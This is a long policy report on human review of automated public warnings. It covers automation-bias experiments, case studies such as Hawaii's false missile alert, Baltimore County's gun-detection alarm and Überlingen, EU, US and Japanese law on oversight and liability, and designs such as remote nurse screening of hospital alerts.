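A reviewer who is awake, well practised and already following the storm can still approve a wrong alert. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequate checking. Even an expert with all the data on the screen can fail to look at it.

People can trust a machine too much both when it sounds an alarm and when it doesn't. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, call obeying an alarm "compliance" and assuming all is well without one "reliance". Approving a drafted flood alert without looking at the second gauge is compliance. A forecaster who does paperwork all night because the software has drafted no alerts is showing reliance, and will miss the flood if the gauge has jammed. The two habits are partly independent, so a forecaster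 who has learned to doubt the software's alarms may still assume that no alarm means no flood.

### What people catch in experiments

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight and gave some of the students a computer aid that was usually right. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right. The aid sometimes failed to report an event that the gauges showed, or recommended a step that the gauges contradicted.

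Professionals did no better in a related simulator study, *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998). All 21 airline pilots who received a false engine fire warning shut the engine down, even though the other instruments showed it was normal. About two thirds later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The table compares these results with Yan's experiment on people who approved each of an AI assistant's actions.

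| Who was checking | What the machine got wrong | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Students with a flight aid | It did not report an event | 59% (students without the aid caught 97%) |
| Students with a flight aid | It recommended a wrong step | About 35% |
| Airline pilots | It reported an engine fire that did not exist | None |
| The least experienced radiologists | It suggested a wrong rating | About 20% |
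| The most experienced radiologists | It suggested a wrong rating | About 46% |
| Lay people approving an AI assistant's actions | It proposed something the user had not asked for | 60% |

Experience helped the radiologists a good deal, but even the most experienced got more than half of the scans with a wrong suggestion wrong. They rated about 82 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right.

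The worked example of when review is worthwhile assumed that a reviewer would catch 80 per cent of false alerts. These figures make that assumption unsafe unless an agency has measured the rate. They can't be used to estimate what a duty forecaster would catch, because the tasks differ too much and none involved a public warning. The students with the flight aid missed errors even though they had everything they needed to find them, so giving reviewers a second gauge doesn't guarantee that they will use it.

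Experiments usually last an hour or two, while real reviewers do the job for months. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors who had to review at least five of an AI assistant's conversations a week for a university term. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their corrections made any difference. The lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. A better interface made the work more interesting, but the tutors still doubted whether it mattered. These conditions might lead reviewers to stop trying, but Faas and colleagues did not measure how many errors the tutors caught, so the study doesn't show whether these tutors did.

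### How much of the decision belongs to the person

An agency may also want to know how much a reviewer contributes to its decisions overall. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate this. They start with how hard it is to predict the final action, such as whether an alert goes out. They then work out how much of that uncertainty would remain for someone who already knew the machine's information and recommendation. In their model, only the person can account for what remains, so they treat it as the person's share of causal responsibility:

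responsibility = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the final action, and Y is what the machine has measured, concluded and recommended. H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, in bits. It is zero for a certain outcome and one bit for a fair coin toss. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows Y.

Suppose flood software recommends sending an alert on 50 of 100 doubtful nights and not sending one on the other 50. The forecaster overrules each recommendation equally often, so alerts still go out on 50 nights, and H(Z), the entropy of the final decision, is one bit.

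| Recommendations overruled, out of each 50 | Uncertainty that remains | Forecaster's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 0% |
| 1 | 0.14 bits | 14% |
| 5 | 0.47 bits | 47% |
| 25 | 1 bit | 100% |

The last row describes a forecaster who ignores the software and tosses a coin. The measure assigns that forecaster full responsibility because it is based on how poorly the machine's output predicts the person's choices, not on how good those choices are. A high score is therefore no evidence of effective oversight. A score of zero is more informative, because it means the agency would have sent exactly the same alerts without the reviewer.

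Douer and Meyer used the measure to work out how much an ideal reviewer should contribute, meaning one who combines all the information perfectly and weighs the two kinds of error as the software's designers did. If the software is more than twice as sensitive as the person (sensitivity is the ability to tell a real danger from noise), the person's share falls below 20 per cent, and if it is more than three times as sensitive, the share is close to zero. When the two are equally sensitive, the person's share is about 40 to 60 per cent if both are good and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor.

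In this model, a person who must approve an action and a person who can veto it may have the same share, because both have the same information and the final say. Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference between being in the loop and being on the loop is not always as large as people think. But the model leaves out time, so it can't represent a forecaster who is asleep or has only ten seconds to decide.

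People also trust good machines too little. In Douer and Meyer's 2019 experiment, 60 students played quality inspectors and judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed them how a computer had classified the item. For half of the students, the good and defective items were hard to tell apart by eye. When these students had an accurate computer, which flagged 87 per cent of the defective items and 13 per cent of the good ones, their ideal share of the decision was 12 per cent. Their actual share was 46 per cent, and they would have done better by always following the light.

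That experiment helps balance the ones on automation bias. Telling staff to be more sceptical could make an office with good sensors perform worse, because staff would hold back more real alerts.

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) applied the measure to real alerts in an Israeli cheese factory. A sensor alerts the control room when a milk tank is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month, a sensor in one of the 30 tanks fails and signals that a full tank is empty. If the operator presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk, which costs 5,040 shekels on average. Climbing up to look into the tank takes 15 minutes, which costs 750 shekels in lost production if the tank is empty.

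The alerts are correct 99.975 per cent of the time, while operators estimate that they remember correctly which tanks are full about nine times in ten. If an alert sounds when the operator thinks the tank is full, there is still a 99.8 per cent chance that it is empty. Checking would then cost about 748 shekels on average, compared with about 11 for pressing the button. The best policy is always to obey the alert, so the operator's share of responsibility is zero.

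Douer and colleagues then described an accident of this kind to five people at the factory. The control-room operator thought the person who pressed the button had acted mostly correctly. The shift supervisor held that person fully responsible, and the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker largely agreed with the supervisor. Five people are too few to generalise from, but an alerting authority with very reliable sensors could easily make the same mistake and blame its duty officer for a false alert that no sensible officer would have stopped.

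### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

Douer and Meyer's formula applies to people who respond to a machine's output, but in Hawaii a person sent an alert when no machine had detected anything. At 8:07 on a Saturday morning, a warning officer at the state's emergency management agency sent a warning to phones, televisions and radios across the islands that a ballistic missile was on its way.

The officer was responding to a drill. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasters and phone networks. The night supervisor decided to surprise the incoming day shift with a missile drill during the handover, because that was a hard time to respond well. The day supervisor knew about the drill but thought it was for the outgoing staff, so was not in place to supervise it.

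The night supervisor then rang the day shift, pretending to be the military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but wrongly included "This is not a drill", a sentence from the script for a real attack.

Three officers heard the call over a speakerphone. The one at the alerting terminal later reported hearing only "This is not a drill" and believing that the attack was real, while the others understood that it was an exercise. Wiley could not rule out that the officer had known it was a drill and chosen the wrong item from the menu, because the officer refused to speak to the FCC. According to *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, by Oliveira (2018), a retired general who investigated for the state, colleagues said that the same officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before.

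The menu listed the test alert and the live alert together. After the officer chose the live one, the software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The same prompt appeared before a test. An officer would click "yes" whether they believed a missile was coming or thought they had selected the test, so the prompt could not prevent either mistake.

According to the FCC's final report, as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, Hawaii's emergency management agency did not require a second officer to confirm a missile alert. Oliveira found that staff had practised the procedure 26 times, but the agency had replaced its alerting software only a month earlier and had given them just basic training in the new program.

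The staff learned of the mistake at once, when their own phones sounded. Telling the public took much longer.

| Time | What the agency did | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 to 8:12 | Told callers and the counties that the alert was false, then cancelled it | 5 |
| 8:12 to 8:27 | Rang officials and broadcasters, and posted on social media | 15 |
| 8:27 to 8:31 | Discussed which type of message to send, and consulted FEMA | 4 |
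| 8:31 to 8:45 | Wrote the correction and sent it to phones, televisions and radios | 14 |

A supervisor told the officer who had sent the alert to cancel it. According to Oliveira, the officer "just sat there and didn't respond", and a colleague took over the mouse. The cancellation kept the alert from reaching any more phones, such as those that had been switched off, but it did not notify people who had already seen the alert. The governor shared the agency's correction on Twitter at 8:24 and later said a forgotten password had delayed the post.

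Accounts differ about the call to FEMA. Oliveira found that the agency wrongly believed it had to consult FEMA before sending a correction. But DHS OIG's *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018) reports that staff told federal inspectors they knew they didn't need permission and only wanted advice. The inspectors also found that a state official had first described the correction as going out after "authorization" from FEMA, and that FEMA had asked for the wording to be changed. The call accounts for little of the delay, since everyone agreed on the message type within 45 seconds of FEMA answering.

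The agency did not start discussing a correction through the alerting system until 20 minutes after the false alert, and took another 18 minutes to send one. Its 20-step missile checklist had no step for a false alert. The agency's planners had already noticed the need for an all-clear message, and Oliveira concluded that having one ready would have prevented the delay.

In Hawaii, requiring human approval offered no protection because the person who could approve the alert made the mistake. People who want a human decision before every alert tend to picture a different case, in which the person stops a machine's mistake. An automatic system would not necessarily have done better in Hawaii, since software that received a realistic drill message by accident could also have sent it on.

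### Baltimore County, 20 October 2025

Reviewers caught a false alert in a suburb of Baltimore, but armed police came anyway. Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School, was eating crisps outside with friends after football practice and put the empty bag in a pocket. Minutes later, according to The Baltimore Banner, several police officers pointed their guns at the teenager, then handcuffed and searched him, finding the crisp bag.

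Omnilert, a program that scans the school district's security camera footage for guns, had sent an alert. The company told the newspaper that the lighting on the bag had made it look like a gun. The Baltimore Banner reported that Maryland's inspector general for education instead concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand.

When the district bought the software in 2023, it planned to have the company check each detection, according to Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023). By 2025 its own safety staff were doing so. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

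- **7:04 p.m.** The software sent the alert for review.
- **7:05 to 7:06.** Two school safety managers and a police department official looked at it and cancelled it.
- **7:17.** The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who rang the local police station because it was after hours.
- **7:23.** Police arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The reviewers assessed the alert correctly in two minutes at most, but the software had sent it to 15 people, ten of them in the police department, without waiting for the review. The principal opened the link in the text message and enlarged the picture on a phone, where it was easy to overlook the second message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police who had already cleared the school grounds.

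The district says its reviewers decide whether to call the police. But the reviewers were not in the loop by Baum and Laux's causal test, because the police could come without their approval. The district meant the principal's copy of the alert for awareness only, which would have put the principal in what Wilson and colleagues call an information loop. But a principal who sees a picture of a possible gun can start a police response by phone.

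Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than one per cent required a call to the police, so a two-minute human check prevents a great deal of harm with little delay. But the unchecked alert went to 15 people at the same time, any of whom could undo that benefit.

### The Patriot crews

Soldiers who operate the American Patriot air defence system supervise software that tracks and classifies objects in the sky. In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed all three people aboard.

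The first was a British Tornado bomber, returning to its base in Kuwait before dawn on 23 March. The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared showing an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying at them. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, they electronically asked the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply. The object met all the criteria for an attack, so they fired. They had about 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

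The battery crew checked the software's classification, but the check could not have exposed the mistake. They took the aircraft's silence as a sign of an enemy, when a friendly aircraft with a fault would also have been silent. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably because it had lost power, though it seemed to the aircrew to be working, according to FlightGlobal's report on the British inquiry. Coalition aircraft also sent a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery didn't have the codes needed to read it, according to SpaceWar's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown*.

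Other information could have helped. The software used general criteria for anti-radiation missiles and did not account for Iraq having no aircraft flying to launch them. A headquarters with a wider view might have known that a Tornado was due back, but parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, as FlightGlobal reported. The battery was therefore in "autonomous mode", which here meant working without the rest of the network. The crew were also newly trained.

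Caplin (2004), the British defence minister responsible, told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules for self-defence. A better trained crew that was equally cautious might also have fired. The crew launched the missile themselves, so they were in the loop for that decision, but their approval added little to what the software had already supplied.

The second aircraft was a US Navy jet flown by Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). A database of AI failures, which reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists White's death as a misclassification followed by approval to fire, which would mean that a person again confirmed the software's mistake.

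### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

The Patriot crews had too little information to doubt their software. An air traffic controller also lacked information when a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were flying at the same height on crossing paths over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both aircraft carried a collision alert system that coordinates its instructions, telling one pilot to climb and the other to descend. The controller intervened without knowing that this system was already dealing with the danger.

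One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and was also busy with a late arrival at another airport. Germany's accident investigators later reconstructed the final two minutes:

| Time before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 2 minutes | An alert warned controllers in Karlsruhe, who tried to ring Zurich but could not get through |
| 43 seconds | The Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend |
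| 36 seconds | The automatic systems told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 32 seconds | A ground-based alert sounded in the Zurich control room, but nobody noticed it |
| 29 seconds | The controller repeated the instruction to descend |
| 13 seconds | The Boeing's crew radioed that they were descending, but the controller did not take in the message |

The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed the automatic alert, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

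Telling one aircraft to descend was a reasonable way to separate the two based on the controller's radar screen, but the screen did not show what the automatic systems had told the pilots. If the controller had said nothing, both crews would probably have followed their alerts and passed safely. Engineers working on the Zurich centre's systems that night had put the main telephone lines out of use and switched off the visual version of the ground-based alert. Either safeguard might have prompted the controller to act sooner.

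A supervisor who corrects an automatic alert can also make things worse if some people have already acted on it, even if each instruction would have worked on its own. For example, a siren might send a town's residents uphill by the north road, and an official who doesn't know this might then tell drivers to come down by the same road.

### Noticing, acting and getting through

Oversight can fail because nobody notices the error, somebody notices it too late to act, or the correction never reaches the people acting on the alert. The next table sorts these failures by what each person knew and how much time they had.

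| Who could have corrected the error | What they knew | Time they had | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot crew, Tornado | A missile symbol, and no reply to their request | About 60 seconds | Noticing |
| Zurich controller | Both aircraft's positions, but not the automatic instructions | 43 seconds from the first instruction | Acting in time |
| Karlsruhe controllers | That a collision was likely | About 2 minutes | Getting through to Zurich |
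| Hawaii's emergency staff | That the alert was false | People were afraid from the first minute | Getting through to the public |
| Baltimore County's reviewers | That the picture did not show a gun | 17 minutes from the cancellation until police arrived | Getting through to the principal |

More training in spotting errors might have helped the Patriot crew a little if it had taught them how weak their evidence was. It would not have helped the staff in Karlsruhe, Hawaii or Baltimore County, because they already knew that something was wrong.

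Investigators studied these cases because they ended badly, so the cases can't show how often each failure happens. A reviewer who quietly cancels a false alert leaves little record. The experiments count how often people notice an error, but they usually assume that a correct answer takes effect as soon as someone clicks on it. Baltimore County's reviewers would have scored perfectly on a test like that, so an agency that used no other test would not have found the problem there.

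## Who is answerable for an alert, and what the law requires

When an alert goes wrong, somebody has to explain it to the people it harmed or frightened. Baltimore County's reviewers correctly judged the picture of a crisp bag, but armed police still handcuffed a student. It isn't obvious whether the reviewers, the principal, the school district or the software company should answer for that.

Some people conclude that a named person must decide on every alert, because software can't explain its decision at a public hearing or lose its job. An official who may face both has good reason to check carefully. Elish (2019) accepts part of this argument in *Moral Crumple Zones*, since holding a machine accountable does little for justice or the public good.

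But a person or agency can answer for an alert without having approved it. After ShakeAlert's false alert in 2025, members of Congress sent their questions to the director of the USGS, although nobody there had approved the alert. When Japan's automatic system wrongly warned the Tokyo region of strong shaking in July 2020, officials of the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) apologised at a press conference. Blaming individuals can also do harm, because the fears that Bernfeld's emergency managers described can hold back real alerts.

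### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to putting a named person in charge is that they may be blamed for something they could barely control. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, the nearest operator in an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made it worse, but other people had designed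 the control room, and managers had ignored the filter trouble that started the accident.

The other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and left the crew in control, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor on other aircraft.

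Elish also notes that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so almost anything that goes wrong afterwards looks like pilot error. A flood office could create the same problem with a ten-minute veto window. The supplier would meet its contract by providing the ten minutes, and forecasters would be at fault for every false alert that went out, even if they had no second gauge to check.

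Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The technician had no way of seeing the fault, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became widely known. Elish expects operators to become crumple zones, taking the blame for a system's failure, after sudden, well-publicised accidents in which they can see that something is wrong but lack the information or power to fix it. This could apply to false public alerts, which are sudden and very well publicised.

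Elish's cases illustrate how an operator can end up being blamed, but not how often this happens. They concern public perceptions, mostly American ones, and not legal liability, though Elish thinks perceptions can influence official reports and, through them, the law.

### Hawaii's warning officer as a test case

Within weeks of the false missile alert, Hawaii dismissed the officer who sent it, and a headline about the FCC's final report again cited human error. Much of what went wrong was outside the officer's control, including the misleading recording, the confusing menu and the lack of a prepared correction.

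Even so, the officer fits the description only partly, since two colleagues on the same call recognised the drill. Blame also fell on the agency's management, as its administrator resigned and the state's own investigators criticised how the agency was run. And the officer was not left to answer for a wrong judgement made by an automated system.

A forecaster who approved a false flood alert because the only gauge had jammed would be a much clearer case. It would be close to the case at the Israeli cheese factory, where most of the staff interviewed blamed the operator.

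### Which systems the European Union counts as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, attaches most of its duties to "high-risk" systems, which an annex lists by purpose. One entry covers AI that evaluates emergency calls, dispatches or prioritizes emergency services, or triages emergency patients. Another covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

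The examples below come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The infrastructure examples count only if a member state has identified the operator as a critical entity.

| AI system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts emergency calls by urgency and routes responders | Yes | It evaluates calls and affects dispatch |
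| Flags life-threatening calls in a queue, while a person sets the priority | Yes | It still classifies the calls |
| Transcribes unclear calls and picks out keywords | No | It does not evaluate the call |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and sends crews, or recommends where they should go | Yes | It affects when and where crews go |
| Interprets flood or fire risk in advance, for commanders who will decide where to place crews | Exempt | It only prepares a human assessment |
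| Watches weather, earthquakes and social media for early signs of disaster | No | It has no link to dispatch |
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It has a direct safety function |
| Connects water levels to lock management for road traffic, for instance in a flood | Yes | It detects a danger to the road and its users |
| Patrols a heating plant as a robot that can only detect problems | No | It cannot prevent or correct anything |

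None of these examples is software that decides whether to warn the public. A warning tells residents what to do but doesn't dispatch a fire crew, so such software appears to fall outside the emergency entry. If that reading is right, AI that decides whether to warn a town of a flood is usually not high-risk, even though AI that decides which house an ambulance visits first is. The infrastructure entry would cover some warning software, such as a system that protects a road from flooding, but not a general flood alert for people living beside the road.

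The Act doesn't cover many automatic alerts, because its definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, such as software that sounds a siren when a river reaches three metres. The Act also exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, which would include many missile-warning systems.

The guidelines could still change how authorities apply the Act, but they aren't binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national authorities will probably follow the Commission's interpretation.

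The draft is clear that a high-risk system stays high-risk when a person is added to it, because the category depends on what the system is for. A supplier may point to the person's role only as evidence that the software does a narrow or preparatory task. This rules out one use of the "human in the loop" label that Wilson and colleagues object to, which is to excuse a system from closer examination merely because a person is present.

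### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act, as enacted in 2024, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
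- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The overseers' powers must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Article 14 therefore requires that people be able to intervene, but it generally does not require a person to approve each output. When AI identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, however, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for policing and border control.

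Article 14 also names automation bias, which few laws do. The system must enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely on it too much, particularly when it makes recommendations. Awareness alone is weak protection, as the students in the simulated flight showed when they trusted a faulty aid over gauges they knew to be right. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or require a trial with planted errors. A supplier could provide a clear display, a stop button and a warning about over-reliance without testing whether overseers press the button when they should.

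### The duties start in December 2027 at the earliest

None of these oversight duties applied in December 2026. They were due to begin that August, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed by purpose, including emergency calls, dispatch and infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
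| Part of a product that other EU safety laws cover, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Already in use before that date, and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A public emergency call centre that installs call-sorting software in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged until August 2030 before Article 14 applied.

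The same regulation weakened a training duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They must now "take measures to support" that understanding, but under the new text they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

It also rewrote the definition of a safety component, two months after the Commission published its draft guidelines. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A component also qualifies if its failure would endanger them. This definition could cover much warning software, but the infrastructure entry still requires the software to belong to one of the listed services.

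### Who may send alerts in the United States, and who reports the false ones

American rules deal mainly with who may send an alert. Federal agencies and state, local, tribal and territorial governments can apply to use the national alerting system, and FEMA may accept other public or private organisations with a public safety mission. Each authority then sends alerts under its own plans and policies.

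FEMA describes a person sending the alert, which is normal practice, but the rules evidently allow automatic alerts too, since ShakeAlert uses the government's phone alerts. States can also leave open whether a person or an automatic system triggers a warning, as Texas did for sirens in Senate Bill 3.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) forbids anyone to transmit the Emergency Alert System's codes or attention signal outside a real emergency or an authorised test. Since 2018 it has also required broadcasters and cable companies to report a false alert to it within 24 hours of discovering they transmitted one. The FCC only encourages state and local governments, which write most such alerts, to report them. The reporting rule sets no deadline for correcting a false alert publicly, so an agency could take 38 minutes to do so, as Hawaii's did, without anyone breaking the rule.

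In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gives federal guidance on AI oversight. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Its examples include safety-critical functions of emergency services. Within a year, federal agencies had to start testing these systems before use, monitoring them afterwards, training and assessing their operators, and providing suitable human oversight with a fail-safe where practicable.

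The memorandum comes closer than Article 14 to requiring evidence, because agencies must assess operators as well as train them. But it doesn't specify how many wrong outputs an operator should catch. It also binds only federal agencies, so it would cover the National Weather Service if its forecasters relied on AI to issue warnings, but not a county emergency office that did the same.

### Japan makes the agency responsible

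Japan's Meteorological Service Act requires JMA, as an institution, to issue public warnings of dangerous weather, tsunamis and, since 2007, the shaking from an earthquake that has just begun. With narrow exceptions, nobody else may issue such warnings. The national broadcaster, NHK, must transmit them immediately.

The Act makes JMA responsible for warnings without requiring an officer to approve each one. It can therefore cover both automatic earthquake warnings, which leave no time for approval, and tsunami warnings, which staff check. However, it also leaves JMA to decide how much checking is enough.

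The next table compares what the main rules require of people.

| Rule | Must a person approve each alert or output? | Must a person be able to intervene? | Must anyone prove that intervention works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 14, for high-risk AI | Only for remote biometric identification | Yes | No, though the design must allow effective oversight |
| US memorandum M-25-21, for federal high-impact AI | No | Yes, in a way that suits the use | Partly, through testing, monitoring and assessing operators |
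| FEMA's monthly proficiency test | No | No | No, it shows only that staff can send a message |
| Japan's Meteorological Service Act | No | No | No |

### Liability for warning wrongly and for failing to warn

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government over its employees' negligence, but it makes an exception for discretionary decisions, which are those that involve judgement and policy. Injured people who want compensation usually have to show that this exception doesn't apply. In *Brown v. United States* (1986), families of fishermen who died in a storm off New England argued that the Weather Service had failed to repair a buoy and so issued a bad forecast. They won at trial, but the appeals court reversed the decision because maintaining the buoy was discretionary. The exception can protect an agency that sends a false alert or one that sends no alert. State and local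 governments have their own immunity rules, which vary widely.

This protection may discourage clear rules. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the exception doesn't apply when an employee breaks an instruction that leaves no choice. A federal office that orders staff to warn whenever a river passes three metres could be easier to sue after a missed flood than one that tells them to use their judgement. Software that follows the rule every time would remove some of that risk, but the office could still face a claim over a badly maintained gauge.

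A 2006 federal law separately protects phone companies. A company that takes part in the government's phone alerts and meets its obligations isn't liable to subscribers for sending an alert or failing to send one.

In Europe, people may find it easier to sue the supplier. A new EU directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured because warning software was defective would not have to prove that the maker was negligent, but would still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Causation is hard to prove when a person might have ignored the alert anyway.

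Italy went further and prosecuted individuals. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a civil protection official of manslaughter for reassuring residents of L'Aquila shortly before a 2009 earthquake killed more than 300 people. Appeal judges acquitted the scientists in 2014 but only reduced the official's sentence. The case was about false reassurance, since nobody could have predicted the earthquake. A duty officer who tells callers that there is no danger may therefore face a different legal risk from one who has not yet decided whether to send an alert.

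Under Japan's State Redress Act, a public body must usually compensate people for harm that its officials unlawfully cause through negligence. It can recover the money from an official only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The courts applied this law after the 2011 tsunami killed 74 children and ten staff from Okawa Elementary School, where teachers had kept the pupils in the playground for most of the time available to escape.

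In 2016 the trial court found the teachers negligent for what they did that afternoon. In 2018 the appeal court instead placed the fault mainly with the school's leaders and the education board, because the school's emergency plan did not name a safe place to go. Japan's Supreme Court let that judgment stand in 2019. A court that took the same approach to a failed flood siren would look beyond the coordinator on duty to whoever chose the trigger level and provided only one gauge for the river.

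## Designs that keep human oversight effective

A siren's trigger level and the number of gauges it relies on determine much of what the duty officer can do during a flood. The table lists nine designs that could make that officer more useful, with the best evidence for each. "Field" means results measured in a working service, "laboratory" means a controlled experiment, and "reasoning" covers arguments, calculations and lessons from a single accident. None of the field results comes from a public warning agency.

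| Design | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person screens alerts before others see them | Staff stop heeding alerts | Staff at all hours, and delay | Field, in hospitals |
| Veto window that sends by default | Nobody is there to approve | Lost warning time | Laboratory |
| Two-person approval | One person's slip | Twice the staff, and more real alerts held back | Reasoning |
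| Correction message written in advance | A slow correction | Very little | Reasoning |
| Alerts graded by confidence | Doubtful and certain dangers get the same treatment | The software must know how sure it is | Reasoning |
| Agreement between independent sensors | A broken sensor | More sensors, or more missed alerts | Reasoning |
| Triggers agreed in advance | Hesitation and inconsistency | The rule ignores anything its authors left out | Reasoning, though many agencies use them |
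| Regular manual practice | Lost skill | Staff time | Laboratory |
| Planted test cases | Inattention, and error rates that nobody knows | A test could reach the public | Reasoning |

### Nurses who screen alerts for 21 hospitals

Hospitals have tried human screening on a far larger scale than warning agencies have. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, evaluated a service at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals. The service looks for patients on ordinary wards who are about to get much worse:

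1. Every hour, software uses each patient's records to estimate the chance of an unplanned move to intensive care, or death on the ward, within 12 hours.
2. If the chance reaches 8 per cent, the software alerts a specially trained nurse who works remotely. Ward staff see nothing.
3. The remote nurse reads the patient's records and, if they bear out the alert, calls a rapid response nurse at the hospital.
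4. The rapid response nurse assesses the patient and calls the doctor, who may start emergency treatment or arrange palliative care.
5. The remote nurse follows the case to check that the hospital completes these steps.

The remote nurse is in the loop because the hospital team receives no warning unless the nurse calls. Kaiser chose this arrangement to spare ward staff from alert fatigue. In its two pilot hospitals, clinicians had seen the scores on their own screens. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* describes how Kaiser removed those displays before extending the service. Escobar and colleagues also cite a study in which front-line nurses largely ignored another automated score.

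The other 19 hospitals joined one after another between August 2016 and February 2019, so the researchers could compare patients whose alerts reached a nurse with similar patients whose hospital had not yet joined. Patients crossed the alert threshold during 43,949 hospital stays. Within 30 days of crossing it, 15.8 per cent died where the service was running and 20.4 per cent where it was not. After adjusting for age, illness and other differences, Escobar and colleagues estimated that the service was associated with a 16 per cent lower risk of death. They estimated that it prevented about three deaths per 1,000 patients on the wards.

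The study was not a randomised trial, and it can't show which part of the service helped because Kaiser introduced the software, the remote nurses, the response teams and better access to palliative care together. The researchers found no clear change in treatment that would explain the lower death rate, and they say a broad change in hospital culture could have caused it. The software flags only about half of the patients who go on to deteriorate, and the remote nurses can do nothing for those it doesn't flag.

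Still, review makes sense for this kind of alert under the earlier formula. At the 8 per cent threshold, roughly eleven patients in twelve will not deteriorate within 12 hours, and reviewers have plenty of time to read a chart.

AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile by the US government's health research agency, reports that each hospital in the program needed the equivalent of 4.2 full-time response nurses. At 40 hours a week each, that is enough to keep one nurse on duty at all times. An emergency office with one employee can't staff a desk around the clock, but several counties could share a night desk, as Kaiser's hospitals share their remote nurses.

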